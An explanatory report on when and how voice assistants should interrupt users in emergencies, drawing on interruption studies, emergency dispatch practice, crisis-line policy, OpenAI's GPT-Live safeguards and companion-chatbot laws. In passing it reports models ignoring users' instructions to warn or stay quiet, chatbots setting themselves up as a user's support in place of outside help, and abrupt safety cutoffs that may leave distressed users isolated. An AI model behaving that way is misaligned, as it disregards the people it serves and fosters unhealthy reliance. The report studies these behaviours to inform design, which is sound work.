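| Full interruption | The floor, for about three seconds | None | The user talks over it or misses the first words |

A screen message suits someone already reading a recipe on that screen. It is the worst choice for a driver, who has to look away from the road to read it. *Eliciting Spoken Interruptions to Inform Proactive Speech Agent Design* (Edwards, Janssen and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 43 studies of voice systems in cars. These systems made people drive somewhat worse, but not as much as systems that drivers had to look at and touch.

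A tone may be most useful just before a spoken warning. Edwards and colleagues cite other research that found that advance notice of an interruption helps people who are busy with a continuous task, such as a video game. A tone lasting a third of a second would give some notice and make the user less likely to miss the first word.

A doubtful "Hmm?" leaves the user free to ask what is wrong or to ignore it. But it sounds much like "mhm", so somebody who says "I'm pouring in the descaler" may hear it as assent and feel encouraged to go on. The sound is better suited to small doubts, such as whether the user has the right date for a dinner.

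To use the next pause, the assistant should compose its warning while the user talks, store it on the user's device and play it as soon as the user stops. Even the fast design needs two seconds to produce a warning, and the pauses between sentences in Peng and colleagues' test speech were much shorter than that. If the assistant starts composing when the pause begins, the user will be talking again before the first word arrives.

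A single shouted word is as fast as a full interruption, but it has to suit what the user is doing. "Stop!" works in the bathroom because the user is doing only one thing. A driver typing an address might take it as an order to brake, which could cause the crash, so "Road!" would be safer. Since the user can't tell the reason from one word, the assistant should explain immediately afterward, as Dong and colleagues also require.

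How the assistant breaks in should depend on how fast the harm grows. If a user is calmly listing stroke symptoms, the assistant can wait for a pause. It could also start with a gentle signal and become more forceful if the user doesn't respond, but each step takes seconds that someone already tilting a bottle of something dangerous may not have.

### How people interrupt someone who is busy

Edwards and colleagues studied how people interrupt somebody who can't easily stop what they are doing. They showed 52 online workers a recording of Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling blocks together, and told them that a partner was playing it live. When a prompt such as "any pets" or "favorite fruit" appeared, each worker had to ask the partner about it in their own words.

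The workers believed that the partner would rate how disruptive each question was and that the best total score would win a bonus. In half of the 16 trials, the prompt carried the label "urgent" and the rating counted ten times as much. After removing faulty recordings and extreme values, the researchers analysed 709 trials by 46 people:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before speaking | 3.20 s | 3.42 s |
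| Average length of the interruption | 1.40 s | 1.43 s |
| Trials with a polite or hesitant opening | 57 of 352 (16%) | 51 of 357 (14%) |

Only the difference in starting time was statistically significant. It was small, and its direction is odd, because people had more reason to choose the moment carefully when the rating counted tenfold. They seem to have reacted more to the word "urgent" than to the scoring.

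The participants' own accounts fit this. Asked how they had timed the urgent questions, 30 of the 52 said they spoke as soon as they could, compared with nine for the questions not labelled urgent. For the unlabelled questions, 33 said they had watched the game for a good moment, such as when a new block appeared at the top of the screen, compared with 18 for the urgent ones.

Polite openings were rare in both conditions. Only 15% of trials began with a greeting, a name, an apology such as "excuse me" or a hesitation such as "um". Half of the participants never used any of these, while four used them in more than half of their trials. An assistant that skips "excuse me" in an emergency would therefore be doing what most of these people did.

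People also adapted their wording and voice. Many tried to use as few words as possible. One regretted asking a long question, because the game had reached a risky moment by the time they finished asking. Another spoke calmly to avoid startling their partner, which would matter more if the partner were holding a bottle of acid.

The experiment is a limited model for emergency warnings. Nothing serious was at stake, and the speakers were asking questions rather than giving warnings. The player was not talking, so the experiment shows how people break into a task, which is easier than breaking into a sentence. Because the player was a recording, the experiment also can't show which interruptions worked best.

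Later experiments with talking agents have mostly tested whether the agent seems natural. *RESPOND* (2026), a paper on a voice agent that decides in real time whether to respond, cites user studies in which people found agents that support interruptions and backchannels more natural, fluent and engaging than agents that take strict turns. But an agent can be pleasant to talk to and still be bad at getting someone to stop what they are doing. A 2019 experiment on voices in self-driving cars, which Edwards and colleagues cite, is more relevant to emergencies. It found that an assertive voice drew people away from a demanding task more quickly.

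### What emergency call-takers do

Emergency call-takers regularly have to interrupt frightened people, and they often work from a script. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examines an English ambulance service where the call-taker begins by asking whether the patient is breathing, whether they are awake and whether their breathing is noisy. The fixed order is meant to find the most urgent cases first. According to an evaluation the paper cites, these questions helped to identify 75% of the patients who needed an immediate response within 30 seconds.

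Callers, however, expect to begin by saying what has happened. Kirby and colleagues transcribed the openings of 38 calls about patients who were alive when the call was made but whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital. In half the calls, the caller gave the reason for calling during the opening questions. In one call, the caller was asking for an ambulance when the call-taker cut in to ask about the patient's breathing. The caller then began describing how the patient had collapsed, and the call-taker cut in again to ask whether the patient was awake.

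When a call-taker asked another caller whether the patient was breathing normally, the caller answered "yes well" and began to describe a woman who had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker went on to the next question while the caller was still talking. Kirby and colleagues point out that "well" can signal that the answer is not straightforward, and the script may not return to the patient's breathing later. The researchers deliberately included some calls that may have gone badly, so their sample can't show how often this happens. They suggest that call-takers begin by briefly explaining that they will ask some questions and need quick, accurate answers.

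In a famous call from Dallas in January 1984, a dispute over the questions delayed help. Larry Boff telephoned the fire department because his 60-year-old stepmother was having difficulty breathing. NZPA-Reuter's *Nurse argued, and woman died* reports that the nurse who screened the calls argued with him for three minutes and insisted on speaking to the stepmother, who couldn't talk. When Boff swore, a supervisor threatened to hang up. Boff's roommate called back six minutes later and had the same trouble. The nurse sent an ambulance only when she heard that the two men thought the woman was dead. It arrived 12 minutes after the first call began, and paramedics pronounced her dead. An official admitted that the staff had mishandled the call. It is unclear whether a faster ambulance would have saved her.

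*When words fail* (Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen, 1988) analyses this call in detail and argues that what words achieve depends on where they come in a conversation and how the other person treats them. Boff told the nurse outright that this was a life-threatening emergency, which should have been enough, but by then the two were arguing. The sociologist Tanya Stivers, quoted in Park's *The simple words that saves lives*, thinks the caller found the questions antagonistic and didn't realise they were meant to help.

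Call-takers can prevent such a dispute by explaining why they are asking a question. IAED Journal's *Verbal Tools for Dispatch* describes a dispatcher who told callers that paramedics were already being dispatched and that she needed some information for them in the meantime. Her callers then began to cooperate. An assistant could say "Two quick questions for the ambulance" if it has called one.

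Dispatchers also learn to repeat themselves. *Repetitive Persistence* (Darata, 2021) describes a technique in which the call-taker makes a request, gives a reason that matters to the caller, and then repeats both in exactly the same words, volume and tone. Any change may sound like uncertainty and worsen the caller's panic. People find this hard because they tend to raise their voices or go silent under stress, but a synthetic voice could do it easily. The article draws on training material and professional experience and reports no trial of the method.

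*If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* (Perera, Birnie and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten Australian call-takers, who gave similar advice. One stays firm with distressed callers and keeps repeating their names. Another said that callers under stress probably don't listen to a long list of CPR instructions. A third reads the instructions out, then goes through them one step at a time, and found that this helped some callers move a patient after insisting they couldn't.

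Repeating an instruction helps a caller who hasn't taken it in, but if the caller has understood it and disagrees, repeating it prolongs the argument. Coose, in *The Angry Caller*, advises dispatchers to stop and listen once a conversation has turned into an argument.

### Jarvis, an agent that waits or raises its hand

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that interrupts much more politely. It joins a video meeting, follows the discussion and compares it with a document the group has shared. If somebody gets a fact from the document wrong, or nobody can remember it, Jarvis can speak up without being asked.

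The agent first gives people a chance to correct themselves, and normally acts only after detecting the same problem twice. In one mode, it then waits for two seconds of silence before speaking. In the other, it raises a virtual hand and waits for somebody to say "Go ahead, agent". If somebody talks over it for half a second, it stops. In a test with 54 attempts to talk over it, it stopped in 51, typically after about half a second.

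Oh and colleagues tried Jarvis with 23 people in 14 meetings about research papers. The person leading each meeting planted errors for it to find. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times, and 85% of those decisions came within two turns of the problem. Its message was correct in 148 cases, partly correct in 15 and wrong in one.

Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where 5 meant "not intrusive", the average rating was 3.57 for speaking directly and 4.70 for the raised hand. Everybody tried the raised hand second, so some of the difference may come from getting used to the agent.

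Jarvis waited a median of 6.5 seconds for permission to speak, and more than 50 seconds in a tenth of cases, because people let the current speaker finish first. The longest wait was 133 seconds, even though Jarvis is supposed to drop a message after 60. In ten cases, somebody gave the correct fact before Jarvis could. Participants sometimes did this by reading its pending answer on the screen, so a silent message can work well when everyone is looking at the screen.

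The same rules would fail in the bathroom. The user finishes talking at 11.5 seconds, so Jarvis could not speak before 13.5 seconds, 1.5 seconds later than an ordinary turn-based system and six seconds later than an interruption at 7.5 seconds. It might not speak at all, because the user mentions the descaler only once and Jarvis usually needs to detect a problem twice. If it raised its hand at 7.5 seconds and waited the median time, it would start speaking at 14.0 seconds, and only if the user looked at the screen.

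Jarvis can reasonably wait to speak in a meeting because a wrong figure does little harm in a minute and a colleague may notice it. Waiting is more dangerous when someone is cleaning alone, because chlorine gas acts quickly and nobody else is there to notice the problem. The rule for choosing between messages would also need to change. Jarvis replaces a waiting remark when it has a newer one ready, which keeps it up to date in a meeting. In a bathroom, the same rule could replace a warning about gas with a tip about limescale.

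The rule that the assistant stops talking when the user speaks also needs an exception. If the user said "Hang on, what do you mean?", Jarvis would stop, possibly before it had told them what to do. An emergency assistant should finish a two- or three-second warning even if the user talks over it, and then stop immediately.

### A warning, line by line

The bathroom scene shows how these lessons fit together. The times are again invented, and the user falls silent at 8.2 seconds.

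| Time (seconds) | Step | What the assistant says or does |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Name the danger | "Stop! That makes poison gas." |
| 9.2 | Give one action | "Leave the room." |
| 10.2 | Stop | Falls silent, even though it could say more |
| 10.2–13.2 | Listen | Listens for an answer, footsteps or coughing |
| Once the user is safe | Return | "You were telling me about the limescale." |

The assistant says "Stop!" first because the user isn't expecting a voice and may catch only one word. If that is all they hear, they will still probably stop pouring. The assistant then names the danger to give the user a reason to obey. It gives only one more instruction because people under stress miss parts of long instructions, and advice about airing the room can wait until the user is outside.

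The silence afterwards lets the user respond. A call-taker in Perera and colleagues' study warned that a caller may sound cooperative without doing anything, so call-takers try to hear the action or get the caller to confirm it. Footsteps and a closing door would be good signs. If the assistant hears nothing, it can ask "Are you out?"

If the user keeps talking about limescale without responding to the warning, the assistant should repeat it word for word in the same tone. If the user objects, "But I always do it like this", they have heard the warning but don't believe it. The assistant should then give its reason once: "Bleach and acid give off chlorine. Please step outside while we talk."

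To return to the user's subject, the assistant has to remember where it cut them off. *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for the opposite case, in which the user interrupts the assistant, lists what a good recovery requires: stopping, recognising what the user wants to change, taking the new information into account, not repeating what the user has already heard, and resuming at the right step. After interrupting the user, the assistant has to do something similar for the user's train of thought. For example, "You were telling me about the limescale" reminds the user where they were, which "Please continue" does not.

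### Repairing a false alarm

Suppose the user answers, "It's a different bucket." The assistant could say, "Sorry, I thought it was the same one. You were telling me about the limescale." In about four seconds, the assistant has admitted the mistake, explained it and let the user continue. The explanation matters because, as Mackie notes, people forgive a false alarm more easily if they understand its cause. A long apology or a lecture on chlorine would only lengthen the interruption.

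The assistant should treat a protest as proof of a false alarm only if it adds a fact that removes the danger, such as "It's a different bucket." If the user just says "It's fine", the assistant can ask one short question, such as "Is there bleach in that bucket?", and accept a clear answer.

It should then remember the answer, so that the next mention of descaler doesn't set off another warning. Agents can easily get this wrong. Of Jarvis's 164 interventions, 11 repeated something it had already said or was about to say, and one participant found repeated correction "a little embarrassing".

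Many of the call-takers Perera and colleagues interviewed treat an unclear answer about breathing as a possible cardiac arrest, and accept that they may have to backtrack. One would rather send the larger response, start CPR and then say "actually, no, wait, hang on". An assistant can also act before it is sure if a mistaken first instruction would do little harm. Telling someone to leave a bathroom for a minute meets that condition, but telling a driver to brake hard on a motorway doesn't.

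### Handing over to a human

In some emergencies a warning is not enough, and the assistant has to bring in a person. This problem already arises for AI systems that answer non-emergency lines in the United States. Police in La Mesa, California, use one to reduce waiting times, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls* (2026). CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that a system called AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months at an emergency call centre in Indiana.

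More such systems followed in the autumn. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes "Ashley", an agent for the Boulder police that is meant to give human dispatchers more time for urgent calls. The dispatch centre for Utah's Salt Lake Valley scheduled its own assistant to launch on 4 December. Trained dispatchers will continue to handle 911 calls there, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

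Dividing calls by telephone number works only if callers choose the right number. Somebody may ring the routine line about a noisy neighbour and mention halfway through that they can smell smoke. The system then has to transfer the call without waiting for the rest of the complaint. It can interrupt more readily than a kitchen assistant, because a needless transfer takes up perhaps half a minute of a dispatcher's time, and a caller who does have an emergency will be glad to reach a person. The system only needs to say, "I'm putting you through to a dispatcher, stay on the line."

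A transfer can also lose information. Kirby and colleagues cite research on callers who explain the problem before the call-taker asks about it. When the call-taker does ask, these callers take the question as a request for more information and don't repeat what they said. A caller who has told everything to an AI system may likewise assume the dispatcher knows it. The system should therefore pass on the caller's words and address in writing, so the dispatcher can begin with "I have you at 40 Mill Lane. Is your father breathing?"

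The dispatcher may not be free right away, either. One of the Australian call-takers described watching emergency calls wait in the queue and learning about five minutes later that one was a cardiac arrest. Until a person answers, the AI system should stay on the line and give the first instruction, such as to lay the patient flat on the floor. The system should stop talking when the dispatcher comes on, so that the caller has only one voice to follow.

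## Who decides whether the assistant may interrupt

Engineers tend to let others decide whether an assistant may interrupt. Chiang and colleagues, whose mathematics tutor interrupts students, leave the decision to the companies that deploy such a model and the people who use it. The developer could also decide by setting a default, or legislators could decide.

### Users, companies, developers and legislators

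Users have the most obvious claim to decide, because they are the ones who get interrupted. Someone who has switched on warnings about poisonous gas has agreed to them in advance and will probably mind a needless one less. But people choose their settings, if at all, when they aren't thinking about emergencies. Current systems may not follow the user's choice either. Moshi and PersonaPlex hardly ever interrupted about dangers, even after the user had asked them to. Requests for silence can fail too. In tests by Xing and colleagues, Freeze-Omni stayed quiet on request in 88.8% of trials when it had the instruction before the conversation, but in only 5.0% when the user gave it during the conversation.

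The company that deploys the assistant knows where people will use it. An oven maker can switch on fire warnings, and a bank can leave interruptions off on its telephone line. But customers dislike interruptions, so the company also has a commercial reason to keep them off.

A developer's default applies to every user, including the customers of small companies that never considered the question. Developers also control what everyone else can choose, since nobody can switch on a warning that the model can't give. But one default has to suit a cook, a driver and a student rehearsing a speech, and a few firms would choose it for hundreds of millions of people.

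Legislators can decide in public and compel companies to provide warnings they would rather not pay for. But they are badly placed to set the threshold for interrupting, because detectors improve faster than statutes change. A badly drafted law could also distort the threshold. For example, if companies had to pay for missed emergencies but not for false alarms, they would save money by interrupting at almost any hint of danger.

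In practice, all four can influence the decision. A law can set a minimum, the developer can choose a default above it, the company can adapt the default to a kitchen or a car, and the user can change the result. It is harder to decide what to do about people who haven't chosen anything.

### People who never choose

Many users never open the settings, so a developer who leaves the choice to users still makes it for these people by setting the default. If the assistant ships with interruptions switched off, they get no warning of an emergency until they finish talking. The developer needs to justify that default as much as the opposite one.

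A spoken explanation would help. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose that chatbots explain their safety rules before any sensitive subject comes up, much as a therapist explains the limits of therapy at the start. During set-up, a voice assistant could say, "If I hear something dangerous, I may talk over you. You can turn that off." This takes about five seconds. The user would then know that they can refuse interruptions, though this isn't full consent.

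Young children can't give meaningful consent, and they are less likely than adults to know that bleach can be dangerous. A parent should decide for them whether the assistant may interrupt, and few parents would object if it talked over a seven-year-old to stop the child from mixing cleaning products. OpenAI lets parents decide whether a teenager can use ChatGPT Voice, but its launch announcement mentions no separate control over interruptions. The assistant may not detect that a child has picked up the phone, which is a reason to make the default safe for children.

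People who are drunk or confused may have made a sensible choice earlier about being interrupted, and an assistant could record that choice with a setting such as "Warn me even if I've told you to be quiet". In mental health law, a psychiatric advance directive similarly lets a person with mental illness state how they want to be treated in a crisis. The assistant should not try to work out who is drunk, because it could easily mistake the slurred speech of somebody who has had a stroke for drunkenness. Giving every adult the same first warning, however they sound, is simpler and fairer.

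### Informing and compelling

Adults can choose to climb mountains, smoke or stand on wobbly chairs without owing a machine an explanation. Interrupting someone is also a way of claiming authority, which people accept from a parent or an instructor but may resent from a product they bought. This objection holds even when the assistant is right about the danger. Someone who hears for the hundredth time that ladders are dangerous has a fair complaint.

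John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), in which somebody is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought a bystander could pull them back without infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge was only risky, he thought the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they were a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

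A spoken warning is easy to defend by this standard. A user who hears "Stop, that makes chlorine gas" can still decide whether to mix the two liquids. If they didn't know the liquids react, they hadn't chosen the risk, and the warning gives them the chance to choose. The warning delays a user who already knew by about three seconds.

Interrupting becomes harder to defend each time the assistant repeats a warning. A user who answers "I know, I've got the window open and I'm wearing a mask" has heard the warning and made a decision, and the assistant should drop the subject unless somebody else is in danger. A driver who is texting can't claim the same right to be left alone, because texting endangers other people on the road.

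It fails completely when the system does something that the user can't simply ignore:

| What the system does | Whose speech it cuts off | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off its own reply | The assistant's | Carry on talking |
| Talks over the user with a warning | The user's | Ignore it, argue or talk over it |
| Ends the call | Both | Start another call, or give up |
| Notifies a parent or friend | Nobody's | Explain afterwards, but not take the message back |
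| Sends for emergency services | Nobody's | Perhaps turn them away at the door |

The last three actions need much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the assistant should speak if the chance of an emergency is above 1%. If telling a parent would avert the same harm as a warning, but telling them by mistake would do as much damage as a missed emergency, the threshold rises to 50%. Better evidence still doesn't give anyone permission to contact other people, so it matters whether the user agreed to it beforehand.

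### What GPT-Live's safeguards cut short

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-Live include several of the actions in the table. According to OpenAI's system card, the software can steer the model's reply or break it off, show sources of support as text, and play a spoken safety message. In higher-risk cases it can end the voice conversation. When a conversation involves self-harm, the system can offer support from a crisis helpline. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notification if there are signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent.

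Cutting off the model's own reply differs from interrupting the user, because the user can keep speaking and loses only the rest of an answer that might have hurt them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a similar approach to text, in which the company's software automatically blocks replies that go against the model's safety training.

The spoken safety message is harder to classify because OpenAI doesn't state whether the software waits for the user to finish talking. The message is a system interruption if it plays while the user is talking, but if it plays while the assistant is talking, it only replaces one synthetic voice with another. Ending the call goes further than any warning because the user can't reply. OpenAI doesn't specify which cases count as higher-risk, or whether a suicidal user could have their call ended.

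OpenAI also rated the models' replies on sensitive subjects, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Subject | Older voice mode, real users' prompts | GPT-Live-1, real users' prompts | Older voice mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

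The fall in the score for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the assistant, was not statistically significant. OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older mode handled badly, so the scores don't describe typical conversations. Such tests also tend to favor the newer model. The ratings don't measure timing, so an assistant could score 1 and still cut off a despairing user mid-sentence.

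### When being heard is the help

A user who talks about suicide may be in immediate danger, but may also have started the conversation because nobody else was listening. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent, explicitly or implicitly. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that was about a million people a week. If the rate is the same among the 150 million who speak to ChatGPT, roughly 225,000 of them express such planning or intent each week.

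Counsellors at the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the national crisis line in the United States, must ask everyone who makes contact whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. The counsellor then listens to the person's story, asks about anything missing from it and works out a safety plan with them.

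Five minutes is long enough for six uninterrupted turns of 49 seconds, so an assistant that followed this guidance would ask its questions early but would not need to talk over anyone.

The guide calls a risk imminent if the person is likely to do something very soon that could kill them. A counsellor may conclude this if the person says they want to die and intend to, and has the means to act. Even then, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) tells counsellors to work with the person and choose the least invasive action that can keep them safe. Sending emergency services without the person's consent is a last resort, but counsellors must do it if the person can't or won't act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already under way.

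A supervisor then reviews every case in which the centre sent emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked. The guide's reason is that accountability is essential when somebody loses the right to choose. An automatic system that ends a call or alerts a parent also takes away some choice, so its operator should review those decisions.

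Some people oppose intervention without consent even as a last resort. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that 988 has made such interventions systematic, and calls for them to end. This matters for voice assistants because a user who expects the assistant to report them may stop mentioning suicide, and then it can't help them at all. But under a complete ban, nobody could send help to a person who has taken an overdose and refuses an ambulance.

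There is little evidence on how abrupt redirection affects people. Ni and Yang describe a user who felt that a chatbot understood them completely until an automatic safety warning broke off the conversation, leaving them distressed and isolated. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and suspect that it discourages people from seeking help again. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, based on users' accounts and on parallels with therapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment. They propose a gradual transition in which the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, explains the rule that limits it, offers at least two safe options and lets the user pick.

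*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 text chatbots. All of them recommended outside help when the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, 99.7% of the time in their first reply. The simulated user then declined up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued to the tenth.

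Neither habit resembles what a good counsellor does. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help after a refusal, only 2.0% asked what was stopping them. Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Nepal and colleagues don't know how persistent a chatbot should be, and because their users were scripted, the study couldn't show whether a reply would make a person feel better or worse. But an assistant that talked over a despairing user to repeat a helpline number would be listening even less than the most persistent of these chatbots. Asking "What makes it hard to call them?" at the next pause would be closer to the crisis line's practice.

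If someone else has to be told, the user can at least choose who. A news summary, Vocolife's *ChatGPT*, describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative as a "Trusted Contact". If automatic checks detect a serious risk, ChatGPT first encourages the user to get in touch with that person. Trained staff then assess the conversation, and if they confirm the danger, the contact may get an alert. Teenagers with linked accounts have less say because their parents are the contact. This is reasonable for most families, but it could make things worse for a teenager who is afraid of a parent.

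### What the law requires

The laws closest to this question cover companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers them to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and refer the user to help. About a dozen states had passed companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

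A company can meet the California and New York requirements without interrupting, because the referral can wait until the user has finished speaking. As introduced, Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) went further and would have required operators to "immediately interrupt a conversation" in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The bill didn't define "interrupt", which could have meant speaking over the user, changing the subject or ending the conversation.

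In February, the Oregon Legislative Assembly replaced that duty with one to keep repeating referrals until the user stopped expressing such thoughts. The version it passed in March also drops the repetition. It requires a referral and leaves the operator to decide on any further intervention based on clinical best practice, an approach much closer to how crisis counsellors work. It also exempts stand-alone smart speakers and voice-activated assistants. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, this law and a similar one in Washington State take effect on 1 January 2027.

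Since 15 July 2026, China has gone further by requiring providers of emotional companions, including those that use audio, to intervene if they detect a threat to a user's life, such as suicidal intent, and to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse (cited in Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

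These requirements mostly concern suicide and self-harm. A company could comply with all the American ones even if its assistant kept discussing limescale with a user who was breathing chlorine.

### Listening for danger

ChatGPT Voice listens during a session that the user opens, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* describes buttons for muting the microphone and leaving. Checking for hazards would keep the microphone on no longer than the session already does, but the software would have to analyse sounds that the assistant would otherwise ignore, such as a cough, an argument in the next room or a partner shouting about bleach. The partner hasn't opened a session or agreed to have their speech analysed.

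An assistant that listened all day could also help somebody who collapsed before opening a session, but it would process everything everyone in the home said. Software on the device could reduce the intrusion by checking a few seconds of sound at a time and deleting them unless it detected a listed hazard. However, developers need recordings of alarms to find out which were false.

They could ask users to share those recordings, as OpenAI did for its safety tests, and take steps to remove personal details, as it also did. China's rules require separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. Users should not have to share recordings of their home life to get a warning about gas.

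An assistant can warn its user without any human hearing the conversation first, which helps protect privacy. A company would be wise to have a person check before it contacts a relative. But with as many false alarms as in the earlier example, staff would listen to 111 harmless private conversations for each real emergency.

### Who answers for a mistake

Harmful interruptions will often be easier to prove than harmful silences, which gives companies another reason to build assistants that wait. If an assistant shouts at a driver, who brakes hard and causes a crash, a recording would show what the assistant said and when. But if a user is poisoned while the assistant waits for the end of a sentence, the user would have to show that the assistant had enough information to recognise the danger and should have spoken.

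Courts in English-speaking countries generally don't oblige people to rescue strangers, but somebody who starts to help must do it with reasonable care. If a court applied that reasoning to voice assistants, a company that advertised emergency warnings might take on a duty that a competitor whose product gave no warnings would avoid. Legislators could correct this by protecting companies from liability if they had tested their warnings properly and published the error rates.

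The companion laws enforce their duties in different ways. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Oregon will let an injured person sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In China, a violation that endangers life and causes harm carries a fine of at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a large company.

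Each party should be responsible for the parts of a voice assistant it controls. The developer should answer for a detector that makes more mistakes than advertised. The company that deploys the assistant should answer for its choice of which hazards to include, so an oven maker that switched off fire warnings would be responsible for that decision. Users accept some of the risk if they turn warnings off after being told what the warnings do, but not if they never opened the settings, even if the terms of service say otherwise.
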